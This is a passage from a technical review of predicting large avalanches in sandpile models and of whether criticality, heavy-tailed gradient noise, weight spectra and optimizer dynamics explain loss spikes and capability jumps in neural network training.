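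*Prediction of Large Events in Directed Sandpiles* (Shah, 2025) distinguishes this sense of "unpredictable" from another that some mathematicians use. They conjecture that no algorithm can find the pile's final state faster than running the pile itself. Even if they are right, alarms could still work, because an alarm needs only the probability of a large avalanche.

Recent earthquake research has been more successful at forecasting over long periods than at short notice. *Earthquake Forecasting Based on b Value and Background Seismicity Rate* tests two predictors: the background rate of earthquakes and the b value, which describes how quickly earthquakes become rarer as magnitude increases. The test used 86 earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more in Yunnan, China, between 2005 and 2024. Both predictors did significantly better than random guessing, and the background rate did better than the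 b value. But the forecasts covered five-year periods, so they showed where the danger was greater and could not warn of a particular earthquake. This is compatible with Geller's position on short-term prediction.

### Alarms based on past avalanches

The alarms that need the least information use only a record of earlier events. Pepke and Carlson (1993), in *Predictability of self-organizing systems*, looked for patterns of small events that preceded large ones in several models related to earthquake faults. They found detectable correlations in every model, and a new precursor based on where the activity occurred worked better than more traditional ones. Shnirman and Shapoval report, however, that large avalanches in the original sandpile followed a quiet period and that precursors adapted from seismology predicted them with very low efficiency.

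Large avalanches in a finite pile tend to be spaced out in time, because each one removes grains needed for the next. Garber and Kantz measured this effect in the original model and concluded that self-organized criticality (SOC) is a poor explanation for extreme events that come in clusters. Strong earthquakes cluster because they have aftershocks.

They and Sarah Hallerberg then used the repulsion to forecast large avalanches, predicting a lower chance of one if another had occurred recently. The forecasts were better for larger avalanches. Shah notes that the method relies on the pile being finite and stops working as the pile's size approaches infinity.

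Sapozhnikov, Shapoval and Shnirman (2024), in *Comparing prediction efficiency in the BTW and Manna sandpiles*, tested an algorithm that expects a large avalanche after a fall in activity. Their results suggest that, as the piles grow without limit, this kind of prediction still works in the Manna model, where toppling grains move to randomly chosen neighbours, but not in the original model. In the Manna model, the avalanche size that the algorithm can predict with a given success rate grows with the width L as L^2.75, the same power as the cutoff. In the original model, it grows as L^3, and 3 is the largest of the several exponents needed to describe that model's avalanches.

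Predictability also depends on which part of the pile is observed. Shah studied a directed sandpile, in which grains land on the top row and move only downwards. His alarm switches off for a fixed time after each large avalanche, then stays on until the next. Across a whole wide pile, the share of large avalanches it caught exceeded the share of time it was on by only about one percentage point, because avalanches in distant places are unrelated. Within a narrow vertical strip, the alarm worked much better, and equally well in piles of 144, 256 and 400 rows.

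Shnirman and Shapoval obtained a stronger result by changing the model's rules. They dropped every grain on the centre of a grid of 128 by 128 sites, and once a site had toppled about ten times in one avalanche, each further toppling there removed ten extra grains. These losses weaken middle-sized avalanches before they reach the edge, so several must carry grains outwards before a very large one can happen. Large avalanches therefore follow an increase in activity, which is the pattern the earthquake algorithms are based on.

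One alarm for large avalanches adds up the medium-sized avalanches of the previous 350 steps, giving more weight to larger ones. If the total exceeds a threshold, the alarm stays on for up to 100 steps. Its settings were chosen on one simulated record and tested on another, in which five million grains fell. The alarm caught 2,185 of 2,601 large avalanches, or 84%, and was on 35% of the time, for a loss of 0.51 (the fraction of avalanches missed plus the fraction of time the alarm was on). The same method failed when the extra destruction of grains was removed from the model.

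A small change in the rules can therefore change the warning sign from unusual quiet to unusual activity. Predicting loss spikes in AI training would require finding the relevant sign in data from training runs, since the sandpile analogy doesn't specify one.

### Alarms based on the state of the pile

Alarms can predict large avalanches much better if they use the state of the pile. In the Manna model, a site topples when it has two or more grains, so every site holds either one grain or none between avalanches. The simplest measure of the pile's load is the share of occupied sites. *Universal predictability of large avalanches in the Manna sandpile model* (Shapoval, Savostianova and Shnirman, 2022) found that avalanches too large for the power-law part of the size distribution are predictable.

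In *Beyond global density in a stochastic sandpile*, Orzechowski, Sienkiewicz and Fronczak (2026) repeated this work with ten times as many extreme events. They used a grid of 128 by 128 sites, counted an avalanche as extreme if it had more than about 220,000 topplings, and found 1,309 of these in 500 million test steps. The share of occupied sites predicted extreme avalanches with an AUC of 0.973. An alarm that sounded when this share was at least 70.99% had a combined error of 0.174.

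The arrangement of the grains matters as well as their number. Among states with exactly the same number of grains, the centre of the pile was more heavily loaded relative to the edges before extreme avalanches than in quiet states. A single measure of this contrast distinguished the two groups with an AUC of 0.97 on the largest grid. The paper's hypothesis is that an avalanche starting in an overloaded centre has further to travel before it loses grains over the edge.

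Using the load and the contrast together reduced the error from 0.170 to 0.059 on the sample used to compare predictors. A neural network trained on the position of every grain reached 0.061, so the two simple measurements predicted as well as the network, although the network used some patterns that the contrast misses.

Even here most alarms would be false. If false alarms made up only 0.01 of the 0.059, the alarm would be on for about five million quiet steps in the test, or roughly 4,000 for every extreme avalanche caught. An extreme avalanche would still be about a hundred times more likely than usual while the alarm was on, because extreme avalanches normally occur only once in 380,000 steps.

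Ramos and colleagues tested prediction on a physical pile, dropping 4-millimetre beads one at a time between two glass plates and photographing the pile after each drop. The experiment took more than 310 hours and 55,000 drops. They measured an avalanche's size by the number of beads that moved, and the sizes followed a power law with exponent 1.6 over almost three orders of magnitude. They also used the photographs to calculate how irregularly the beads were packed, and this disorder tended to rise over the 50 drops before a large avalanche.

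The researchers' alarm was on whenever average disorder was higher than it had been 50 drops earlier. It was on 51% of the time and caught 62% of avalanches of more than 100 beads. Keeping the alarm on for 12 drops after each large avalanche, to catch aftershocks, raised this to 65% with the alarm on half the time. The improvement over chance is modest, and the researchers chose the 50-drop interval from the same data, which may make the result look better than it is. But the alarm reduced the positions of about 3,300 beads to one average, and a better summary might predict avalanches more accurately.

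| Pile | What the alarm used | How often target events occurred | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel beads | Change in average disorder | 1 in 26 steps | 0.89 |
| Sandpile with extra grain loss | Recent middle-sized avalanches | 1 in 1,900 | 0.51 |
| Manna, 128 by 128 | Number of grains | 1 in 380,000 | 0.17 |
| Manna, 128 by 128 | Number of grains and centre-to-edge contrast | 1 in 380,000 | 0.06 |

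The methods in the table can't be ranked fairly against each other because their target events differ so much in rarity. In the Manna model, the error falls steadily as the definition of "extreme" becomes stricter. In very large Manna piles, prediction is near-perfect only for avalanches whose size grows faster than the cutoff, and Shah points out that these are too rare for the forecast to be of much use.

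Total load does not always help predict large avalanches either. In the directed sandpile, Shah proved that the advantage of an alarm based on total load shrinks with the pile's height L as L^(−1/4), so making the pile 16 times taller halves the advantage. Each site can topple at most once per avalanche, which limits avalanche size, and normal variations in the load are too small to affect avalanches much.

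These results refute the claim that large avalanches in critical systems are always unpredictable, but they also show that prediction depends on knowing what to measure. Unlike seismologists, who can't measure the stress throughout a fault, AI developers can record every parameter and gradient in a training run. But they don't yet know which combination of these, if any, corresponds to the load of a sandpile.

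### Critical slowing down

Another set of warning signs comes from systems that are approaching a tuned phase transition. Let x be a system's distance from its resting state. At each step, part of the distance remains and a random shock is added:

x(t + 1) = λ x(t) + shock

Far from the transition, λ is small and the system recovers quickly. As the transition approaches, λ rises towards 1 and recovery slows, which physicists call critical slowing down. The correlation between one value of x and the next, called autocorrelation, equals λ, so it rises too. The variance of x is the variance of the shocks divided by 1 − λ².

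| λ | Steps for a disturbance to halve | Variance of x, relative to the shocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | about 7 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | about 69 | 50 |

An observer can watch these quantities increase without knowing where the transition is. The system must approach the transition slowly for the method to work, because estimating variance and autocorrelation takes many observations. The method can also give a false alarm, because larger shocks raise the variance even if λ stays the same. It can miss a transition if a single large shock pushes the system into a new state without any slowing beforehand.

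*Precursors and prediction of catastrophic avalanches* describes how, as a sandpile that starts empty approaches criticality, topplings become correlated over longer and longer distances until the correlations span the grid. Someone watching the pile fill could see that system-wide avalanches would soon be possible.

Once the pile has reached its critical state, recovery is always slow and fluctuations are always large. These signs show that the pile is critical but are little help in predicting which grain will start a large avalanche. The load of a finite pile still varies around its critical value, and the successful Manna alarms use this variation. They measure the load directly rather than looking for a trend in variance or recovery time.

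Researchers have looked for similar signs before sudden changes in human thinking. *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights* measures how hard it is to predict a mathematician's next action from the ones before. The average score was 0.86 just before an insight and 0.75 at other times. This fits the idea of an approaching transition, but the score was also 0.86 just after an insight, so a high score alone doesn't show that an insight is coming. Any proposed early signal of grokking would also need to be checked for how often it appears when no jump follows.

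### Dragon kings

The physicist Didier Sornette argues that some of the largest events, which he calls dragon kings, don't belong to the same distribution as the rest. They are much larger than a power law fitted to smaller events would predict, and he attributes them to an additional mechanism, such as a feedback that takes hold only under certain conditions. If he is right, extrapolating from small events would underestimate them, but the mechanism might produce its own warning signs. His *Predictability of catastrophic events* (2002) covers subjects including material rupture, earthquakes, financial crashes and human births.

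*Tightening policy and housing price bubbles* describes a model of market crashes by Anders Johansen, Sornette and colleagues in which each trader is in one of two states and tends to imitate certain others. While imitation is weak, a small outside influence has a limited effect on the market. As the strength of imitation, K, approaches a critical value K_c, the effect grows without limit. In one version of the model, the growth also includes oscillations that become faster as K approaches K_c. A forecaster would look for this pattern before the crash. The pattern arises as the market approaches the critical point, so it would not exist in a market that was always critical.

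The first statistical difficulty is that heavy tails often produce a largest event that looks like an outlier. If sizes follow a pure power law with exponent τ, the chance that the largest event is at least r times the second largest is r^(−(τ − 1)), however many events there are. The largest is therefore at least ten times the second largest in 32% of samples when τ = 1.5, and in 3% when τ = 2.5. An analyst who searches 30 data sets with τ = 2.5 should expect to find about one apparent "dragon king" (an outlier produced by a special mechanism), even if none of the data sets has such a mechanism.

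Whether an event looks exceptional also depends on which events are used to fit the power law. Someone who chooses them after seeing the data can make the remaining ones look like outliers. Including several outliers in the fit can have the opposite effect, flattening the estimated tail until none of them stands out. Flexible fitting also weakens the evidence for warning patterns. The oscillating formula for crashes has six adjustable constants, so a good match to one past price rise is weak evidence. Its supporters need to announce forecasts in advance and count the false alarms.

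An excess of very large events matters to a forecaster whatever its cause, and it doesn't always require a separate mechanism. In the sandpile with extra grain loss, the size distribution has a bump above the straight line just before its cutoff, even though every avalanche follows the same toppling rules. Self-organized bistability, described earlier, is another example.

### The cost of limiting avalanches

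Someone who can intervene in a pile may not need to predict its avalanches. *Controlling Avalanche Sizes in the Abelian Sandpile Model* (de Jongh, Járai and colleagues, 2026) studies a controller who may remove one grain before each new one lands. Each removal counts as a fixed number of topplings, and the controller tries to minimize the long-run average of this penalty plus avalanche size.

They solve the problem completely for a single row of L sites, where a site topples at two grains and sends one each way. Without intervention, the average avalanche has (L + 1)(L + 2)/12 topplings. The best policy is to guard a stretch in the middle of the row and remove a grain from it whenever there is one. Cheaper removals justify guarding a longer stretch. For a row of 99 sites, their formulas give these results:

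| Sites guarded | Steps with a removal | Average avalanche, in topplings | Removal cost at which this is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 842 | 1,250 or more |
| The middle site | 51% | 210 | 1,225 to 1,250 |
| The middle 73 sites | 87% | 4.6 | 91 to 105 |

Guarding one well-chosen site reduces the average avalanche size by three quarters. But the controller has to remove a grain on about half of all steps, indefinitely, because new grains keep arriving. The controller only checks whether the guarded sites hold a grain, so it doesn't need a forecast.

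The result may not carry over to a controller who mainly wants to avoid the largest avalanches, or to more complicated piles. The analysis counts every toppling equally, so one avalanche of 1,000 topplings is no worse than 1,000 avalanches of one. A row is also much simpler than a grid, since without intervention it settles into states with at most one empty site. The best policy also depends on how the sites are connected. If every site is connected to every other, it is always optimal either to intervene at every opportunity or never to intervene.

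Other researchers have tried choosing where the next grain lands, temporarily stopping overloaded sites from toppling, or setting off small avalanches on purpose before stress builds up. De Jongh and colleagues note that most of this work relies on simulation. Cajueiro and Andrade computed an optimal strategy for triggering avalanches in a directed sandpile, but only for a four-by-four grid, because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the size of the pile.

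## Criticality and heavy tails inside neural networks

The forecasting argument assumes that training brings a neural network to a critical state. Most research on criticality in neural networks instead studies how a signal crosses a network whose parameters stay fixed. A network consists of layers of units called neurons. An input, such as an image, sets the activity of the first layer. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies these activities by parameters called weights, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and puts the total through a curve called the activation function. The computation from input to output is called a forward pass.

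### Signals passing through layers

A forward pass resembles a branching process, with layers in place of generations. Suppose every layer has N neurons, there are no biases, and the weights are random numbers from a bell curve with variance σ_w²/N. The activation function is tanh, which is nearly a straight line for small totals and levels off at 1 and −1. Let q be the average squared total in a layer, a measure of how strong the signal is. If N is very large and q is small, the next layer has

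q′ ≈ σ_w² (q − 2q²).

For a weak signal, σ_w² therefore acts like the branching ratio. At σ_w² = 0.9 the network is subcritical, and after 50 layers q has fallen to about 0.5% of its starting value. At 1.1 the network is supercritical, and the signal grows by about 10% per layer until the flattening of tanh stops it near q = 0.045. At the critical value of 1 the signal fades slowly, and q is close to 1/(2ℓ) after a large number of layers ℓ. The network only partly resembles a sandpile, because its neurons have no threshold and there are no separate events to count.

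Small differences between inputs also grow or shrink as they pass through a network. Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025) describe two phases in *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*. In the ordered phase, different inputs become more and more alike until a deep network gives almost the same output for all of them. In the chaotic phase, tiny differences grow until similar inputs look unrelated. Researchers call the boundary between the phases the edge of chaos. Tamai and colleagues report that starting a deep network there was necessary but not sufficient for the best performance on unseen examples.

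The usual measure of this growth is the largest Lyapunov exponent, λ₀, the average rate per layer at which the fastest-growing small difference increases. It is negative in a subcritical network, zero at the critical point and positive in a supercritical one. With λ₀ = 0.1, a difference grows about 150-fold over 50 layers.

In all of these cases, an engineer chooses the variance of the weights before training starts, so the transition is tuned. Self-organized criticality (SOC) would require training itself to bring the network to the boundary and keep it there.

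### Avalanches in untrained networks

Ghavasieh and colleagues looked for avalanches in random tanh networks. They fed in random inputs of a fixed strength and used that strength as the threshold. An avalanche lasts for as many layers as the signal stays above the threshold. Its size is how far the signal exceeds the threshold, summed over those layers and scaled for network width. The networks were 3,000 layers deep, with 25 to 1,000 neurons per layer. The researchers drew new random weights after every 5,000 inputs and stopped at about four million avalanches.

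Avalanche sizes followed a power law over more than three orders of magnitude, and durations over more than two. Extrapolated to very wide networks, the exponents were 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration. The results also fit the crackling-noise test fairly well. In the widest networks, the two exponents implied that average size grows as duration to the power 1.59. A direct fit gave 1.53, and matching the shapes of long and short avalanches gave 1.58.

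For each width, the researchers chose the variance, slightly above 1, that made the distributions straightest on logarithmic axes, so the straight lines are weak evidence. The relation between the exponents is better evidence, but the exponents are also very close to the 4/3 and 3/2 that Beggs obtained from coin flips.

A follow-up paper, *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks* (Ghavasieh, 2025), explains the match by starting from the fact that a layer with a finite number of neurons, N, averages its random weights imperfectly. Each layer multiplies q by a factor that fluctuates by about √(2/N), or 4.5% when N is 1,000, so the logarithm of q takes a random walk from layer to layer. The fluctuations also pull the typical signal down by about 1/N per layer, and a variance of 1 + 1/N cancels that pull. For 1,000 neurons this is 1.001, which agrees with the correction the earlier study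 found by trial. The walk has zero drift at only one value of the variance, so the critical point is real. But the avalanches are excursions of a random walk and don't involve a chain of neurons pushing one another over a threshold.

The size exponent of a random network depends partly on the activation function its designer chooses. If the squared activation function contains a term proportional to its input near zero, the random part of the signal can grow as √q, as it does in a population whose members reproduce independently. Avalanches then have exponents of 3/2 for size and 2 for duration, like those of a critical branching process. Ghavasieh checked both cases by simulating the simplified equation for q over 200 million steps, using two activation functions designed for the purpose.

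Starting near the critical point helps a deep network learn. Ghavasieh and colleagues trained 300-layer networks, with 300 neurons per layer, on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Training succeeded in roughly the region where the signal was most sensitive to the variance of the weights. As they increased the variance of the biases, this region shrank until training failed everywhere. Across these settings, the position of peak sensitivity correlated at 0.98 with the point at which training began to work. The researchers measured accuracy only on the training images, so the result concerns whether a network can learn. They do not generally expect trained networks to stay near criticality, because learning a task introduces characteristic scales that move the network away from it.

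### What training does to the critical state

Katsnelson, Vanchurin and Westerhout (2021), in *Self-organized criticality in neural networks*, claim the opposite, that learning generically drives networks to a self-organized critical state. In their theory, neuron activities fluctuate quickly while the weights change slowly, and the interaction between them makes the sizes of weight changes follow a power law over a middle range.

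Their experiment used one MNIST network with two hidden layers, the layers between input and output. They trained it for about 3,000 passes through the data, then tracked a few randomly chosen weights for another 200. Weight changes of intermediate size followed a power law, but the largest changes, which matter most to a forecaster, followed a bell curve and so had a thin tail. The experiment did not measure avalanches, compare networks of different sizes or disturb a network to see whether it returned to the same state. It is evidence for a power law over a limited range of weight changes, which is a much weaker claim than SOC.

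Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, also found heavy tails. They trained three-layer networks on MNIST and drew a link between any two neurons whose activities were strongly correlated. Links spread through the network within about 100 training steps and then thinned out. At the end of training, the number of links per neuron followed a power law over a limited range, with an exponent of about 1.34, and the weights also had a heavy tail. Networks that failed to learn lacked these tails.

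Liu and Wang call the final state quasi-critical. The early transition faded as they made the networks larger, which suggests it may be hard to find in a language model. They also reproduced the distribution of weights with a simple model that strengthens links between correlated neurons and redistributes the rest at random, so this kind of reinforcement can produce a heavy tail without avalanches.

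Measurements of signal propagation suggest that trained networks are not generally attracted to criticality. Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, examined 80 image-recognition models built over a decade. All were supercritical, although more accurate models tended to be closer to the critical point. Measures of criticality alone accounted for 32–50% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7–20% for measures of model size. Since λ₀ is an average per layer, a deeper model can score closer to zero without amplifying small differences any less overall. Vock and Meisel therefore also checked total amplification, which predicted accuracy too. The trend over the decade still does not show that training moves a network toward criticality, because engineers kept the designs that worked.

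The same researchers then observed in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (Vock and Meisel, 2026) that ordinary gradient descent steadily moved an MNIST network with nine hidden layers away from the critical point and into the supercritical regime.

They also designed a rule to supply the missing feedback. It compares how much a neuron's activity varies across images with the average variation in the images themselves. If the activity varies too much, the rule weakens some of the neuron's incoming weights, and if it varies too little, it strengthens them. Without any other learning, the rule brought subcritical and supercritical networks to the same state, with λ₀ near zero and equally strong activity at the input and the output. SOC requires this kind of correction from both sides. However, the target is partly built in, because the rule pushes every neuron towards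 the activity level of the input.

When Vock and Meisel applied the rule after each step of gradient descent, a strong enough version kept the network near the critical point. But accuracy fell as they strengthened the rule, and was highest with gradient descent alone. The rule and the gradient tended to move the weights in partly opposite directions. In the 2025 paper, the researchers had added to the loss a penalty for distance from the critical point, and accuracy rose. Criticality may therefore be compatible with good performance if the gradient can balance the two goals. In both papers, however, ordinary training left the network supercritical, and the researchers had to add the rule or the penalty to bring it back toward the critical point.

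Recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward, can end up on the other side. In *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ren and Feng (2026) trained these networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The memory held between 8 and 128 numbers, each counted as a neuron. A neuron was active when its value was unusually far from its average, and an avalanche was an unbroken run of words during which at least one neuron was active.

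In the smallest networks, the branching ratio rose during training and reached about 0.9 near the point of best performance. Avalanche sizes then followed a power law with a cutoff. Larger networks had lower ratios and stayed subcritical throughout. Most networks of all sizes still reached about 87% accuracy, so they didn't need to be near-critical to do the task.

Even a branching ratio of 0.9 is not very close to the critical point, since the average avalanche in a simple branching process then has only 10 events. The exponent in the smallest networks also changed substantially with the threshold for counting a neuron as active. Ren and Feng suggest that each review has its own branching ratio, always below 1, and that pooling the reviews produces the apparent power law. Pooling different exponential distributions had the same effect in the earlier example of training runs.

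Trained networks therefore end up on both sides of the critical point, at distances that depend on their design and size. A restoring force like the sandpile's would bring them to the same place from either side.

### Heavy-tailed gradient noise

Heavy tails could also enter training through the updates. Each update uses the gradient from one batch of examples. Gradient noise is the random difference between this gradient and the gradient over the whole data set.

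In *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Simsekli, Sagun and Gurbuzbalaban modelled gradient noise with α-stable distributions, where α lies between 0 and 2. At 2 the distribution is a bell curve. Below 2 its variance is infinite and its density falls as x^(−(1+α)) for large x. With such noise, training would include occasional long jumps, and a network could leave a low-loss region in a single step instead of drifting out slowly. They found that the noise was far from a bell curve in every configuration they tried, and that larger batches made very little difference. An extended paper, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), repeats the finding and covers the most common network designs.

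Varying the batch size is a useful test for heavy-tailed noise because an average of α-stable values is still α-stable, while an average of values with finite variance approaches a bell curve as the batch grows. Averaging over 1,000 examples makes bell-curve noise about 32 times smaller. If α is 1.5, the noise becomes only 10 times smaller and keeps its heavy tail.

*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) reports that this does happen when batches are large enough. Only a small part of the noise failed a standard test for a bell curve. The paper also criticizes the method of the earlier studies, because estimating α assumes that the noise belongs to the α-stable family and so cannot test that assumption. In addition, a finite data set has a largest gradient at any given moment, so infinite variance can only be an approximation over some range.

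Even a clear heavy tail would not require a critical state. Consider a model with a single weight, and let w be the distance of that weight from its best value. After each batch,

w′ = (1 − ηa)w + noise.

Here η is the learning rate and a is the average of x² over the inputs x in the batch. Suppose the inputs and the noise in the data both follow bell curves. Most batches bring w closer to zero, but a batch with a large a makes it overshoot zero and land further away. This is random multiplication, as with the firms that double or halve, and it also gives a power law.

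With one example per batch and inputs of variance 1, the tail exponent is 5 at a learning rate of 0.38 and 3 at 0.67. For a batch of b examples, the variance of w becomes infinite once the learning rate reaches 2b/(b + 2), which is 0.67 for one example and 1.67 for ten. The developer's settings therefore determine how heavy the tail is, and the model has no avalanches.

Rare training examples are another possible source of heavy tails. Liu and Wang found that the loss on individual examples became heavy-tailed after the first 100 or so steps, when their network had learned most digits but was still badly wrong about a few. They link the largest deviations in the gradient to these examples. If that link is right, a large update would reflect which examples happened to be in the batch, and counting small updates would reveal little about the network's internal state.

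### Heavy-tailed weight spectra

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney looked for heavy tails in the weights of trained networks. The weights between two layers form a matrix W, and the eigenvalues of WᵀW measure how strongly the layer stretches signals in different directions. If the weights are independent random numbers from a bell curve, the eigenvalues of a large matrix lie in a band with a sharp upper edge. In many trained networks, the eigenvalues extend far beyond that edge, and the density of the largest ones falls roughly as a power law whose exponent is also called α.

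In Martin and Mahoney's theory, heavy-tailed self-regularization, this is a sign that training has built strong correlations into the weights. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) describes the process as self-organization towards a critical regime between order and chaos. The theory is attractive in practice because α can give an idea of a model's quality without test data.

The meaning of particular α values is less settled. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), an α between 2 and 4 indicates a well-trained layer, one above 4 indicates a layer that is still nearly random, and one below 2 is associated with overfitting. But *Distributed Specialization* reports that researchers often interpret values below 2 as signs of SOC. An α below 2 could therefore indicate either a critical state or an overfitted layer.

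The power law itself is also uncertain. *SETOL* (2025), a recent restatement of the theory, notes that a power law with a cutoff sometimes fits better, as expected for a finite matrix. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) compared power-law and exponential fits for the weight matrices of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Only one matrix, in the first layer, was consistently closer to a power law across data sets and model designs. Comparing a power law with an exponential is also a weaker test than comparing it with a lognormal.

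*Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) compares several mechanisms that could give a matrix a power-law spectrum. In one, the matrix entries are drawn independently from a heavy-tailed distribution. The spectrum then has a heavy tail even though training has created no correlations among the weights.

A heavy-tailed spectrum also does not guarantee a good model. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) replaced the step that rescales signals inside a language model with one that limits their size. In one comparison, 92.2% of the modified model's layers were in the power-law range, compared with 63.6% of the standard model's, but the modified model's loss on unseen text was 27.9% higher.

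The larger problem for forecasting is that a spectrum's exponent describes how eigenvalues are distributed in one set of weights at one moment, so it cannot be used to estimate how often large changes occur during training.

### Critical brains and language models

The critical brain hypothesis holds that brains operate near a critical point, but how they would stay there is an open question. *Criticality in spreading processes without time-scale separation and the critical brain hypothesis* (2019) lists SOC among the candidate mechanisms, along with learning and a balance between excitatory and inhibitory neurons.

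One proposal extends the hypothesis to language models because a little extra training, or even a single prompt, can sometimes change a model's behaviour drastically, as a small push can in a critical system. If the proposal is right, large activations would form avalanches across layers or successive words, and avalanche sizes would approach a power law with an exponent of about 1.5 just before new capabilities emerge. Developers who intervened during this window would need only a tenth to a hundredth as much human feedback to shape the model's behaviour.

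Nobody appears to have published a test of the prediction about avalanches. *PLDR-LLMs Reason At Self-Organized Criticality* (2026) directly claims SOC for one family of language models, but the claim is about reasoning, not the timing of new capabilities. The closest measurements from real language-model training are in *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which, like Wang's work on grokking, studies cascades in gradients instead of activations. Ren and Feng tracked activation avalanches during training, but in small networks that learned one task gradually.

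A test would need many checkpoints from before and after a jump, and a definition of an avalanche fixed in advance. Defining an avalanche is difficult because transformers usually add each layer's output to its input and rescale the signal, so the strength of the original input is not a sensible threshold. Ghavasieh and colleagues had this problem in ResNets, image networks that also add inputs to outputs, and had to set a separate threshold for every layer. The power laws were weaker in the ResNets than in their simpler networks.

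The target of 1.5 is also less distinctive than it seems, because random networks can have a size exponent of 4/3 or 1.5 depending on the activation function. Ren and Feng also obtained different exponents by changing the threshold. With 1,000 independent avalanches, the standard error would be only about 0.016, so the choice of threshold could matter far more than sampling error. Researchers would also have to check how often the exponent comes close to 1.5 without a new capability following.

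Even if the exponent did reach 1.5 at the right moments, avalanches in a forward pass are not themselves capability jumps. They spread across layers, or across the words of one text, while the weights stay fixed, whereas a capability jump consists of a change in the weights over training steps. A sandpile avalanche rearranges the grains, but the four million avalanches that Ghavasieh and colleagues obtained from random networks left the weights unchanged. To forecast jumps from activation avalanches, researchers would have to show that the avalanches at one checkpoint predict how much the model's abilities will change by the next.

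## Loss spikes: causes, sizes and warnings

Of all the abrupt events in AI training, loss spikes look most like sandpile avalanches. They happen while training is changing the weights, unlike avalanches in a forward pass, which leave the weights unchanged. Each batch changes the weights slightly. Most of these updates lower the loss a little, but occasionally one raises it sharply. Whether spikes and sandpile avalanches also share a mechanism depends on what causes the spikes, and researchers have found several causes.

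### The edge of stability

The closest match to a sandpile appears in plain gradient descent, the simplest way to train a network. Suppose the loss along one direction is λx²/2, where x is the distance from the lowest point and λ is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises on either side. With learning rate η, each update changes x to

x′ = (1 − ηλ)x.

The distance x from the lowest point shrinks with each update if the curvature λ is below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Above that limit, every update overshoots the lowest point and lands further away on the other side. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 190, the distance shrinks by 10% per update. At 210, it grows by 10% per update and is 117 times as large after 50 updates.

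*Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research that Cohen and colleagues began in 2021 on how real networks behave near this limit. When researchers compute each gradient from the whole data set, the largest curvature rises during training until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there. The loss jumps up and down from one update to the next but keeps falling over longer periods. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

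Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 why the curvature stops rising. Large oscillations along the sharpest direction push the network towards a flatter region. A simplified version of the argument needs two equations, where S is the largest curvature and x is the distance along that direction:

x′ = (1 − ηS)x

S′ = S + a − bx²

Here a is the slow rise in curvature per update, and b is how strongly the oscillation lowers it. These equations work much like Buendía and colleagues' two sandpile equations, with curvature in place of the grains and x² in place of the toppling sites. The curvature S rises while x is small. Once S passes 2/η, x grows, and a large x brings S back down. When both S and x² are steady, S = 2/η and x² = a/b, so a small a leaves the curvature at the threshold with only a small oscillation.

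The edge of stability therefore has a slow drive, a threshold, a quick release and feedback that pushes the curvature back towards the threshold from above or below. Nobody has to tune the curvature either. If a developer halves the learning rate, the threshold doubles and the curvature climbs towards the new value.

This mechanism lacks the chain of events that makes a large avalanche. The overshoot happens along one direction, and nothing makes it set off others elsewhere, so there is no branching ratio that could equal 1. When the changes per update are small, the two equations also produce a regular cycle of bursts of about the same size, whereas bursts in a system with self-organized criticality (SOC) have no typical size. A real network has many directions, and interactions between them might widen the range of sizes. To make the case for SOC, researchers would need to find such interactions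 and a cutoff in burst size that grows with the network.

These oscillations are also much milder than the loss spikes that worry developers of large models. According to Bai and colleagues, the network oscillates when it exceeds the limit briefly, while a sustained overshoot produces a spike.

### Adam's slow reaction

Most developers train language models with an algorithm called Adam, which gives each parameter its own step size. Adam keeps a running average, v, of each parameter's squared gradient, g², and divides the update by √v:

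v′ = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The setting β₂ determines how long old gradients affect the average, v. If the gradients fell to zero, v would take about 690 updates to halve at the common default of 0.999, and about 14 at 0.95.

Bai and colleagues trace loss spikes to this memory. They describe a cycle with five stages:

1. The loss falls steadily and the gradients shrink.
2. The average v shrinks with them, which makes the effective step size, η/√v, larger.
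3. The steps become too large for the curvature. Updates overshoot and the gradients start to grow, but v still reflects the earlier small gradients and keeps falling.
4. The gradients become large enough to raise v.
5. The effective step size drops below the limit and the loss recovers.

They demonstrated the cycle on a loss with a single parameter, θ²/2, whose curvature is always 1. Adam also averages recent gradients, and with the usual setting for that average, the theoretical limit on η/√v is 38. The ratio reached about 38 just before the spike at every learning rate they tried. In one run, the network crossed the limit at update 782, but v kept falling until update 845. When the researchers shortened the memory of both of Adam's averages, v responded immediately and the loss only oscillated.

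Another explanation of spikes is that networks reach more sharply curved regions as their loss falls. That may happen too, but spikes don't require it, because the curvature in this example never changes. Like a sandpile, the example has a slow build-up, a threshold, a sudden release and a reset. But it has only one parameter, so a release can't spread to others. A series of spikes is therefore not evidence of avalanches.

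The same pattern appeared in larger networks. A transformer with about 10 million parameters had seven spikes. Before each one, v fell by 0.1% per update in parts of the network, which is the rate expected if new gradients were adding almost nothing to v. In a language model with 187 million parameters, lowering β₂, a setting developers choose, made spikes less frequent.

### Heavy-tailed data

Spikes can also come from the random choice of examples in each batch. *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models* (Tian and Paquette, 2026) reproduced them in a form of linear regression. That model's curvature is fixed, so it lacks the feedback that operates at the edge of stability. If each gradient came from the whole data set, its loss would either settle or grow without limit.

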